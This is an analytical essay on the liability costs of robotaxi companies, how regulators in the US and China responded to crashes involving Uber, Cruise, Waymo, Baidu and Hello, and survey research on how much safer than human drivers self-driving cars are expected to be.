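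In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo as compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The total of about $243 million covers a serious injury as well as a death, and more than four fifths of it is punitive damages.

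The case is an uncertain guide to robotaxis because a human was supposed to be driving. The jury valued the two losses at about $129 million, and Tesla's share of that compensation was only a third. A robotaxi has no driver to bear the other two thirds, so the company could owe the full amount. But the jury also heard Musk's public claims about Autopilot, and the plaintiffs argued that such marketing encouraged drivers to pay less attention. That argument wouldn't apply to a robotaxi company, because its passengers don't need to watch the road.

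Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, and dozens of similar cases are moving through the courts, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Several outside parties filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to punish, and that the jury put most of the fault on the driver. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit were three times Tesla's own share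 of the compensation, the total would fall to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief, lists the appeal as pending.

### Liability cost per mile

A simple formula connects these payments with safety:

liability cost per mile = attributable deaths per mile × average payment per death

A company that pays more per death than a driver does can make up for it by causing fewer deaths. The two costs are equal when

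safety multiple = company's average payment ÷ driver's average payment

With Smith's medians, the required multiple is 1.75 for settlements and 2.5 for awards. The lower figure is close to the 1.6 implied by the experiment with American and Canadian judges. The multiple is much higher if the comparison is with a driver who has only the minimum policy, because a company that settles for $700,000 pays 23 times as much as that driver's insurer.

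A robotaxi company, however, has to earn enough from fares to pay its claims, not match the costs of the cheapest motorist. The table uses a human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and counts every death as the company's fault, which exaggerates the cost, since other people would cause some of them. The $10 million per death is high compared with Smith's medians, but it is about what the robotaxi company Cruise reportedly paid a pedestrian who survived.

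| Average payment per death | Cost per mile at a multiple of 1 | At a multiple of 2 | At a multiple of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700,000 (median settlement, defective vehicle) | 0.8 cents | 0.4 cents | 0.08 cents |
| $5 million (median award, defective vehicle) | 6 cents | 3 cents | 0.6 cents |
| $10 million | 12 cents | 6 cents | 1.2 cents |
| $19.5 million (compensation for Benavides's death) | 23 cents | 12 cents | 2.3 cents |
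| $243 million (the whole Tesla verdict) | $2.92 | $1.46 | 29 cents |

Robotaxi fares vary by city and time of day, but an old ride-hailing fare gives a cautious comparison. Smith put a typical UberX trip in Atlanta at $1.13 a mile, and Waymo's rides have generally cost more. At $10 million per death, a fleet no safer than human drivers would spend about a tenth of that fare on death claims, and a fleet twice as safe would spend about a twentieth, so either could stay in business. If every death cost $243 million, the first fleet would owe more than twice what its passengers paid, and even a fleet ten times as safe as human drivers would lose a quarter of its revenue.

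Ordinary compensation therefore does not force a company to be far safer than human drivers before it can operate. Verdicts like the one against Tesla could, but only if they became common. Suppose a company paid $10 million for each of 99 deaths and $243 million for the hundredth. It would pay $12.3 million per death on average, and its cost at a multiple of 1 would rise from 12 cents a mile to 15. If one death in ten led to a $243 million verdict, the cost would be 40 cents a mile.

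### Companies that employ human drivers

Trucking firms with human drivers have faced very large verdicts for years, so software can't be the reason for them. The American Transportation Research Institute found that the average verdict among those above $1 million rose from $2.3 million in 2010 to $22.3 million in 2018. That average leaves out smaller verdicts and all settlements, and the trucking industry, which funds the institute, wants limits on lawsuits.

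In *Werner v. Blake*, a Houston jury ordered a trucking company to pay nearly $90 million over a crash its driver had not started. In December 2014 a pickup carrying a family lost control on an icy Texas interstate, crossed the median and ended up in front of an oncoming Werner truck. A seven-year-old boy died, and his sister was left paralysed. The family argued that the truck was going too fast for the ice and that Werner had trained and supervised its driver badly, and in 2018 the jury agreed. The Texas Supreme Court overturned the verdict in June 2025 because it considered the pickup's loss of control the only legal cause of the injuries, so the family got nothing from Werner.

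Verdicts often shrink before anyone pays them. Smith cites a 1989 federal study of product liability cases in five states, which found that appeals and later negotiations cut the total awarded by 43 per cent and reduced 71 per cent of the awards of $1 million or more. Some large awards survive, however. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court recently upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017.

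Car rental gives a cleaner comparison between companies and private people. Until 2005, perhaps a dozen states made rental firms pay when their customers drove negligently. The firms had not driven or built the cars, and the customers were ordinary motorists. The industry put the cost at more than $100 million a year, and Smith infers that victims probably could not have collected that money from the drivers. The estimate may be high, because it came from firms that were asking Congress to end the rule, which Congress did. A defendant able to pay was enough to create the extra cost, whether or not juries disliked companies.

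Families still look for a defendant who can pay when the driver cannot. Salkowski (2026), in *Families sue Uber, driver's estate over Tucson crash that killed 4*, reports that relatives of three of the dead are suing the estate of the 82-year-old Uber driver involved and Uber itself, which they accuse of negligently hiring and keeping him. The difference in liability would therefore be smaller between a robotaxi company and a ride-hailing or trucking firm than between a robotaxi company and a private motorist.

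### A larger share of a smaller total

Marchant and Bazzi think a self-driving car maker's liability could rise even if its cars crash less often, because people will sue it over crashes that somebody else caused. In December 2017, a motorcyclist in San Francisco ran into a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt that General Motors was testing. The police blamed only the rider in their report, but he sued the company, which settled on terms his lawyer called satisfactory. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that any lawyer would have taken the case if a person had been driving the Bolt. They also expect quick settlements to attract more claims, and a few big wins to attract many more lawyers.

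Smith accepts much of this. He imagines a careless driver who runs a stop sign and hits another car, badly injuring the people inside. If a person was driving the second car sensibly, its passengers have no claim against her. But if the car was driving itself, they can argue that it should have detected that the careless driver wasn't slowing down. Even if a jury put most of the fault on the careless driver, the passengers might still collect some or all of their damages from the self-driving car's maker.

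Smith expects total crash costs to shrink, and thinks the AV industry will probably bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie". To estimate what the industry would pay, he assumed that AVs did all the driving in the United States and that the industry covered 54 per cent of everything crashes cost society, including pain and lost life. That came to 17 cents a mile if the cars were no safer than human drivers, 8 cents if they halved crash costs and 3 cents if they cut them by 80 per cent. Smith called these amounts large but "not extraordinarily so". He acknowledged that the 54 per cent, which he took from the share of economic losses that insurers cover now, was essentially arbitrary.

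His figures also allow a comparison with what motorists already pay. The average policyholder spent about $520 a year on liability insurance, or 4.6 cents a mile at 11,300 miles a year. Seventeen cents is about 3.7 times that. On these assumptions, a fleet roughly four times as safe as human drivers would pay no more per mile in liability than motorists pay in premiums, although it would compensate its victims much more fully. The comparison covers injuries and property damage as well as deaths. It slightly favours the fleet, because part of a premium pays for the insurer's expenses.

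Marchant and Bazzi object that the estimate leaves out punitive damages, which they consider the greatest liability risk for AV companies. That is a fair criticism. Smith reports medians because a few massive awards distort the averages, but a company has to pay those awards too, so the formula needs the average.

The evidence on how often juries award punitive damages is inconsistent. One publisher of legal data found that 4 to 27 per cent of the product liability awards it examined from 2008 to 2014 included them, compared with 1 per cent of awards for negligent driving. A government study of state courts in 2005 found them in 1 per cent of the product liability cases that plaintiffs won. Most punitive awards are far smaller than the one against Tesla. In a review of 18 product liability opinions that Smith cites, the median was about $16 million before the courts reduced it and $10 million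 afterwards. If one death in ten brought an extra $10 million, the average payment per death would rise by $1 million, or 1.2 cents a mile at the human death rate. Punitive damages would have to be frequent and very large to overturn Smith's conclusion.

Jurors could nevertheless judge a large fleet more harshly than its safety deserves. Marchant and Bazzi describe an experiment in which adults eligible for jury service compared two chemical companies, one with two accidents in 10,000 trips and the other with two in 50,000. Participants judged them equally reckless, although the first company's accident rate was five times as high. Marchant and Bazzi think this tendency to ignore the number of trips may help AV makers, since safer cars should have few accidents. It would help a small fleet, but a very large one would have deaths every year even if its cars were many times safer than human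 drivers, and jurors who ignored the miles driven would hold each death against the company.

### Claims against AV companies so far

There is little direct evidence of what a robotaxi death costs a company. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while a human operator on board was meant to be watching the road. Her relatives settled within two weeks for an undisclosed amount. In January 2025 a person died in a San Francisco pile-up that included an empty Waymo. Reyes Law cites a local report that this was the first fatal crash involving a driverless car and that Waymo was not blamed. No jury is publicly known to have decided a death claim against a robotaxi operator.

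The recent lawsuits over deaths concern driver assistance. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman in her seventies. The driver told the authorities that an automated driving-assistance system was engaged (Gil, 2026, *Tesla Driver Who Plowed Into Texas Home Was Allegedly Using 'Autopilot' Feature*). Within a week, the woman's family sued the driver and Tesla, alleging a defective design (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*).

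Waymo has faced at least one injury suit of the kind Marchant and Bazzi predicted. In February 2025 a passenger getting out of a stopped Waymo in San Francisco allegedly opened the door into the path of a cyclist, Jenifer Hanki. A passenger in a human-driven taxi could have done the same thing. Hanki is suing Waymo and its parent company, Alphabet, for punitive damages as well as compensation.

Insurance claims cover many more crashes than lawsuits do. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, according to DK Law. At those rates, a fleet could pay about 8 times as much per property claim and 12.5 times as much per injury claim before its costs exceeded those of human drivers. If death claims fell by the same proportion as injury claims, the company could pay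 $5 million for a death where a driver's insurer paid $400,000.

The study could not show whether they had, because it covered only 25.3 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 0.3 deaths. It counted only two injury claims against Waymo, so one more would have lowered the multiple for injuries by a third.

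## How regulators and politicians respond to a single crash

A robotaxi company can insure itself against lawsuits and spread the cost over its fares, but it has much less protection against losing its permit, because it can't collect fares without one.

### One permit for the whole fleet

A state can control a whole robotaxi fleet through one or two permits. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend a permit immediately if it sees an unreasonable risk to the public. A suspension has no set length, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The company can ask for a hearing, but its cars stay off the road in the meantime, and the police may impound any that keep running. After a human driver causes a fatal crash, a state can take away only that driver's licence.

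The official who approved a fleet also has a personal reason to stop it. If a robotaxi kills somebody a month after getting its permit, reporters will ask who issued the permit. But suppose the official suspends a fleet that has a safety multiple of 10 and covers 100 million miles a year, and human drivers take over its trips. At the 2025 fatality rate, a year's suspension would lead to about one extra death on average. Nobody could tell which of that year's road deaths it was, so nobody would blame the official. If the fleet covered a billion miles a year, the suspension would lead to about ten extra deaths, which would be just as hard to trace. Caution leads to few extra deaths while fleets are small, but officials will get little warning when it starts to lead to many.

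Some politicians have reason to keep the cars running because they have welcomed the industry and do not want it to leave. When Waymo launched in Dallas in February 2026, Mayor Eric Johnson praised self-driving cars as an "innovative transportation option" (Dallas Observer, 2026).

Officials also hear about AV crashes that they would never hear about if a private motorist were involved. NHTSA has a standing order that requires AV companies to report crashes, including ones that other people cause. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a July 2026 crash in Los Angeles in which a car hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and hit a Waymo. Waymo had to report it to the federal government. Austin keeps a public dashboard of AV incidents, which listed 31 for 2026 when the Dallas Observer counted.

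### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when an Uber test car hit her. The car's software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but kept reclassifying her and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on her phone.

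Uber stopped its road tests in every city. Eight days after the crash, Governor Doug Ducey suspended the company's permission to test in Arizona. He had publicly welcomed Uber's cars to the state in 2016, after the company's dispute with California's regulators, so he was more open to blame than most governors.

In November 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing that the state had allowed.

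A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez, the car's human supervisor, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years' probation. Uber resumed limited testing in Pittsburgh at the end of 2018 and sold its self-driving unit two years later. The criminal law thus treated the supervisor as the driver, much as participants in the experiments by Awad and colleagues did, while the governor's order applied to the company.

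### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 10 August 2023, California's utilities commission, which licenses paid rides, allowed the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise to charge fares in San Francisco at any time of day (CPUC, 2023). General Motors (GM) controlled Cruise. On the evening of 2 October, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman on a downtown street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car.

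The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024) reports that the car had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. The woman reached hospital in a critical condition and survived.

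Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Lawyers Cruise later hired concluded that its employees had planned to rely on the full video to show what had happened, but that internet problems had disrupted all but one of the meetings. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. The CPUC received it on 19 October, two weeks after requesting it, according to a sworn statement by one of the CPUC's employees.

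The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then withdrew its whole American fleet, including the cars with human drivers. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and GM replaced most of the management and laid off nearly a quarter of the staff.

The payments that followed came to no more than about $12.6 million, which was small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had put into Cruise. Cruise reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million. It paid the utilities commission $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) reports was the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information. It also agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000.

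GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. In its announcement, GM (2024) blamed the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, and did not mention the crash. The suspension surely made both problems worse, since Cruise lost a year of fares while Waymo kept expanding. But GM also expected to save more than $1 billion a year by restructuring, and it might have closed an expensive business anyway, so the whole $10 billion should not be attributed to one crash.

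### The crash and the missing information

Cruise's downfall had two causes that are only partly separable: the crash and the company's failure to disclose what happened. The settlement compensated the injured woman, while both fines punished the failure to disclose. The criminal charge concerned a false record, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise had given NHTSA the full video the day after the crash, but its written report left out the dragging, and it did not correct this in a later report.

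The suspension is harder to attribute to a single cause, because the DMV stopped the commercial service on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The first ground would have applied even if every official had seen the full video on 3 October, because a car that moves off with a person underneath it has a dangerous fault that other cars with the same software might share.

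The DMV did not act for 11 days after it received the full video, so the dragging alone probably would not have brought the same penalty, although the agency may have needed time to study the footage. A regulator also depends on the company's own data to decide whether a fault is fixed, so concealment makes a suspension harder to lift as well as easier to impose. A company that had been open would probably still have faced some restriction, but perhaps a shorter one.

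Cruise's safety and engineering staff had asked whether to take the fleet off the road. Mathews reports that Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, replied that the data did not justify it. Vogt often talked to employees about the people drunk drivers kill. He may have been right about average crash rates, but the DMV was asking whether the cars could respond safely to a pedestrian who had already been hit.

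City politicians were hostile to robotaxis before and after the crash, but only the state could suspend the service. Mission Local (2024) reports that local critics renewed their attacks when the settlement became public. The state officials who had approved the expansion over the city's complaints were in an awkward position, and a suspension at least showed that they could control the company.

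### Waymo in Santa Monica and Dallas

On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school in Santa Monica and ran into the road between two vehicles. An empty Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. The limit was 25 mph, although a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet away, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car braked but hit the girl, who fell and then walked to the kerb. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

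In its defence, Waymo said that the car had slowed to less than 6 mph before it hit the girl, and that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's model (Education Week, 2026). An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

NHTSA opened its investigation five days after the crash, and the NTSB is also investigating. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency wants to know whether the car was cautious enough given that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo's model does not settle this question, because it compares how quickly the car and a human would have braked in the same situation, and a careful human might have been driving more slowly before the girl appeared.

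The Dallas crash in August was much more serious, though the Waymo played a far smaller part in it. A man stepped into the road outside a crosswalk, and an SUV hit him from behind at about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. According to Waymo, its car had detected the man from 150 feet away and slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph in case he crossed into its lane (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*). The impact threw him about 30 feet into the Waymo's left rear side, and he later died in hospital. Police said nobody was at fault.

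In both San Francisco and Dallas, a human driver threw a pedestrian towards a robotaxi, which belonged to Cruise in San Francisco and Waymo in Dallas. The Dallas victim died and the San Francisco victim lived, yet only Cruise is reported to have lost a permit. The AV commentator Brad Templeton, whom Alvarez cites, attributes this to how Cruise handled the aftermath. Waymo, by contrast, quickly shared its car's speed and reactions with the police and the public. Templeton's explanation is reasonable, but Waymo's car also stopped immediately and didn't drag the victim, so Waymo had nothing comparable to hide. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how officials would treat an honest company whose car had done what Cruise's did.

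### Waymo and the school buses

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports of Waymos passing stopped school buses. On 10 December, Waymo told the agency that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles. This kind of recall is a software update, so the cars do not have to go back to a garage, but it covers every car running the affected version.

The problem continued after the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo met a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals, the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the Waymo drove past. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers,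 and nobody crashed.

The NTSB is investigating Waymo's part in this and similar incidents. It has good reason to, because the software or the remote staff could make the same mistake at thousands of bus stops.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, this time into whether the recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June, after several of them drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

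### Permit freezes in China

Chinese officials have responded more broadly than American ones. On 6 December 2025, a robotaxi operated by Hello, a bike-sharing company, ran over two pedestrians at a crosswalk in Zhuzhou, a city in Hunan province. Police and passers-by had to lift the car to free one of them. Both went into intensive care, according to The Wire China. Hello had started its trial there weeks earlier, with cars acquired from the technology company Baidu's robotaxi service. The Wire China quotes an unnamed person familiar with the matter who blamed a wet road and a hasty launch.

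Hello's robotaxi service stopped before the police had decided who was at fault for the crash, according to Jiemian News' *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*. Hello's customer service told Jiemian that the company had suspended operations, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1538* attributes the suspension to the authorities. The restriction covered Zhuzhou and did not affect other companies' fleets elsewhere.

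An incident with no reported injuries led China to stop issuing new robotaxi permits nationwide. On 31 March 2026 more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, and Fortune (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The permit freeze followed in April. Companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The authorities also suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan. Its competitors Pony AI and WeRide could keep running their existing cars but could not expand, and their shares fell by about 2 per cent.

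Safety was only one of the government's concerns. It had already frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that Baidu's robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. It also wants Chinese companies to beat Waymo. Poe Zhao, an analyst interviewed by The Wire China, expects continued tension between the central government's ambition and local officials' caution.

Chinese authorities began allowing robotaxi expansion again fairly quickly this time. Regulators finished an industry-wide review in late June, and some cities then began issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). People in Wuhan saw Baidu's cars on the streets again in early July, some with safety drivers. Neither the government nor Baidu has publicly explained the failure in any detail.

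### After an ordinary fatal crash

When a human driver kills somebody, the police usually investigate, and a prosecutor may bring charges. In many states a moment's carelessness is not enough for a serious charge, so prosecutors concentrate on drivers who were drunk or reckless, or who fled. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom, examined pedestrian deaths in five San Francisco Bay Area counties from 2007 to 2011. It found that 60 per cent of the 238 drivers whom the police considered at fault or suspected of a crime faced no criminal charges. These figures are old and cover only the Bay Area, but that is where Cruise lost its permit.

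The NTSB chooses which road crashes to investigate, and it takes on a few dozen a year at most. Well over 99 per cent of fatal crashes therefore get no NTSB investigation, but the agency has investigated one incident in which a Waymo caused minor injuries and another in which a Waymo hit nobody.

Crashes involving driver-assistance systems get more official attention than ordinary crashes but less than driverless ones. In the past decade, NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance or self-driving technology, including the crash into the house in Katy, Texas. Fortune (2026) reports that more than a dozen of those crashes were fatal. Yet no state has barred Teslas with driver assistance from its roads, as California barred Cruise after a crash that killed nobody. Having a human supervisor protects a company from suspension as well as from blame,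 because a Tesla owner needs no special permit to use driver assistance and officials therefore have no permit to suspend.

### Fault, harm and candour

The table compares the main cases by the harm people suffered and what officials did.

| Case | Worst harm | Conduct of the car or company | Main official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Death | Software and human supervisor both failed | State suspended testing |
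| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Critical injuries | Car dragged a pedestrian; company omitted this | State suspended driverless permits |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025–26 | No crash in the January case | Cars passed stopped buses | Federal investigations, before and after a recall |
| Hello, Zhuzhou, 2025 | Two people in intensive care | Car ran over people at a crosswalk | Suspension in one city |
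| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | Minor injuries | Still under investigation | Two federal investigations |
| Baidu, Wuhan, 2026 | No reported injuries | More than 100 cars stopped at once | National freeze on new permits |
| Waymo, Dallas, 2026 | Death | No fault, according to police | No reported suspension |

The severity of the harm is a poor predictor of how regulators and politicians respond. The Dallas death affected Waymo less than a survivor's injuries affected Cruise, and the Wuhan breakdown led to a wider restriction than the Zhuzhou crash. Severity can be just as poor a predictor of public anger. In October 2025 a Waymo car killed a cat called Kitkat in San Francisco, and KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the death led to an outcry and calls for stricter regulation.

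Fault matters more, though officials sometimes act before anyone has established it. They seem most concerned about failures that could happen again across a fleet, such as a car that can't detect a person underneath it or a hundred cars that stop together. Wuhan is therefore the best available evidence for the effect of concentration, because a hundred private cars that broke down on the same day in a hundred different places would not have led to a national review.

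Candour clearly mattered in California, where regulators can suspend a permit for misrepresentation alone. Whether openness with the public matters in China is less clear, since permits resumed there without any public explanation, although Baidu may have told regulators much more in private.

None of these responses depended on a published figure for how many times safer the cars were than human drivers. Safer cars should have fewer crashes that could lead to a suspension, but a good average offers little defence after such a crash. A company whose cars are on average ten times safer than human drivers could still lose its permit over a single failure that a human would have avoided, especially if it gave regulators an incomplete account.

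American officials may have become more measured since 2023. They have investigated Waymo repeatedly and required reports from it, but they have mostly let it keep driving while it fixes its software. Even the state order of November 2026 applied only to California's freeways, whereas the DMV had stopped all of Cruise's driverless cars. But the two companies are hard to compare, because Waymo has been more open and none of its known crashes resembles the dragging in San Francisco. No authority appears to have found a driverless robotaxi at fault for a person's death yet, so Mawakana's prediction that society will accept such a death is untested.

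## How much safer people say self-driving cars must be

Officials who decide whether to suspend a fleet have no agreed figure for how safe it should be. People in the industry have offered guesses, some of them extreme. *Death by automation* (Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus, 2020) reports that Amnon Shashua, a maker of self-driving technology, thought the cars would have to be a thousand times safer than ordinary ones.

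When researchers ask the public how safe self-driving cars must be, the answers range from about 1.5 times as safe as human drivers to several hundred times as safe. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions. Some studies ask which risks society should accept, some ask whether people would ride in the car themselves, and others ask people to choose between policies that would kill different numbers of people.

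### Four to five times as safe

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China. Each respondent rated a series of traffic risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". About half rated the risks for human-driven vehicles, and the others rated them for a future in which self-driving vehicles provided daily transport. Nobody had to compare the two kinds of vehicle or say how many times safer self-driving vehicles should be.

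The researchers calculated the multiple from the survey answers. For each risk, they worked out the share of respondents who found it easy to accept or fully acceptable, then fitted a curve relating that share to the size of the risk. They then read off the risk that a given share of people would accept from each kind of vehicle, and divided the human-driven figure by the self-driving one. The table shows some of the results for deaths. It draws on a later paper, *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, who reused the Chinese data and repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea.

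| Share of people who accept the risk | Yearly risk of death, human-driven (China) | Yearly risk of death, self-driving (China) | Ratio, China | Ratio, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 123,000 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1 in 476,000 | 1 in 2 million | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 1 in 21 million | 1 in 133 million | 6.4 | 8.7 |

Across six levels of acceptance from 30 to 80 per cent, the ratio averaged 4.7 in China and 5.5 in South Korea. The researchers summarise this as "4–5 times as safe", although the Korean average is slightly higher. The ratios for less serious harm were mostly lower, averaging 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea for injuries, and 3.5 in both countries for property damage.

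These ratios are large partly because people respond weakly to differences between very small risks. At any given risk of death, only about 12 percentage points fewer people accepted self-driving vehicles than human-driven ones. But cutting the risk to a tenth raised acceptance by only 17 to 28 points, depending on the country and the vehicle, so closing the 12-point gap takes a large cut in risk. If respondents had distinguished more sharply between one in 100,000 and one in a million, the same reluctance about machines would have produced a smaller ratio. Liu, Wang and Vincent acknowledge that many people struggle with numbers like these. The highest Chinese ratios are the least reliable, because they depend on risks below one in 10 million, the smallest that anyone judged.

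The researchers who ran the Chinese survey called its results "not conclusive" in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, and hoped to repeat it elsewhere. The Korean survey repeated it, and Liu, Wang and Vincent then ran a more direct test. They told 120 young Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver and asked them to rate how acceptable the risk of a ride was, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 4.6, the same as another group had given a human taxi driver of average safety. A self-driving taxi only as safe as the human had scored 4.0. This fits the figure of four to five times as safe, but the researchers tested no multiple between one and five. The gap was small enough that a taxi twice as safe might also have closed it.

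### Where the hundredfold figure comes from

Liu, Yang and Xu also proposed a much stricter standard. They borrowed a scheme from industrial safety that sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A self-driving car less safe than human drivers would be unacceptable, and a car four to five times as safe would be tolerable. To be broadly acceptable, it would need to be about a hundred times safer than present traffic.

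The figure of "two orders of magnitude" comes from comparing the risk people would accept with the actual risk on the roads. Half of the Tianjin respondents would accept a yearly risk of one in 2 million from self-driving vehicles. Road crashes killed about 17.4 people in every 100,000 worldwide a year, roughly 350 times that risk, according to Insurance Journal's *How Safe Must Driverless Vehicles Be to Be Accepted?*.

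Most of that gap exists for human drivers too. As the table shows, half of the respondents would accept only one death per 476,000 people from human drivers. The World Health Organization's estimate for China was 18.8 deaths per 100,000 people, about 90 times that risk. The gap is about four times as large for self-driving vehicles. In South Korea, the actual risk was 8 times what half of the respondents would accept from human drivers and 38 times what they would accept from self-driving vehicles.

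Similarly, when psychologists asked ordinary people about cars in 1978, and again in 2016, the answers implied that driving would have to be five to eight times less deadly to be acceptable. People kept driving anyway. Liu, Wang and Vincent suggest that people put up with more risk than they call acceptable because they want the benefits of having cars. The hundredfold figure is mostly evidence that people dislike road deaths. It doesn't show how much extra safety they demand because a machine replaces the driver, let alone because a company is responsible.

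### Willingness to ride

A person can accept the risks self-driving cars pose to society and still refuse to ride in one. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies, with 4,566 participants in total, on how safe self-driving cars would have to be for Americans to ride in them.

In the first study, 1,745 people from a nationally representative panel imagined riding with Uber or Lyft. Some were told that the companies offered self-driving cars, and others that the companies measured how safely each human driver drove. They used a slider to set how much safer than the average driver the vehicle had to be before they would ride. A setting of 50 per cent meant that it would avoid half of the accidents that average drivers have, and 100 per cent meant that it would avoid all of them. Only 11 per cent of the people asked about self-driving cars would ride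 in one that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver. When the vehicle avoided 75 or 90 per cent of accidents, people were less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver.

The other two studies asked for a percentile instead, the share of American drivers the vehicle would have to be safer than. In the last and largest, with 1,925 online workers, respondents on average wanted an AV to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers, and a human driving them to be safer than 68 per cent.

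Converting a percentile into a safety multiple requires knowing how crash risk varies between drivers. The driver at the 79th percentile might have half the average crash rate, or a tenth. Shariff and colleagues also suspected that many people in their first study had confused the two scales, treating the percentage of accidents avoided as a percentile. Their second study may have added to the confusion, because the question explained safety with examples of cars "10%" and "50%" safer than the average human and then asked for the answer as a percentile.

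These studies also measure demand for rides, which is different from tolerance of deaths. Someone who would never ride in a robotaxi may be content to let others do so, and a keen passenger may still want the company punished when one of its cars kills a cyclist.

### How much one death counts

Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring tolerance of deaths. In April and May 2018, they asked 412 people, mostly recruited near car parks in The Hague and Delft, to choose between transport policies for 2045, when about half of Dutch traffic would be self-driving. Each policy had a yearly number of deaths caused by conventional cars, by technical failures of self-driving vehicles, and by malicious acts such as hacking. Each also had a reduction in travel time, which the researchers included partly so that people would not simply pick the policy with the fewest total deaths.

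The researchers used the pattern of choices to estimate how much each kind of death counted. A death from a technical failure in an AV counted 1.54 times as much as a death caused by a human driver, and a death from hacking counted 2.22 times as much. A weight of 1.54 means that, on average, respondents were indifferent between a policy with 100 extra deaths from technical failures and one with 154 extra deaths caused by human drivers. At that weight, AVs that killed about two thirds as many people as human drivers would have seemed no worse to these respondents.

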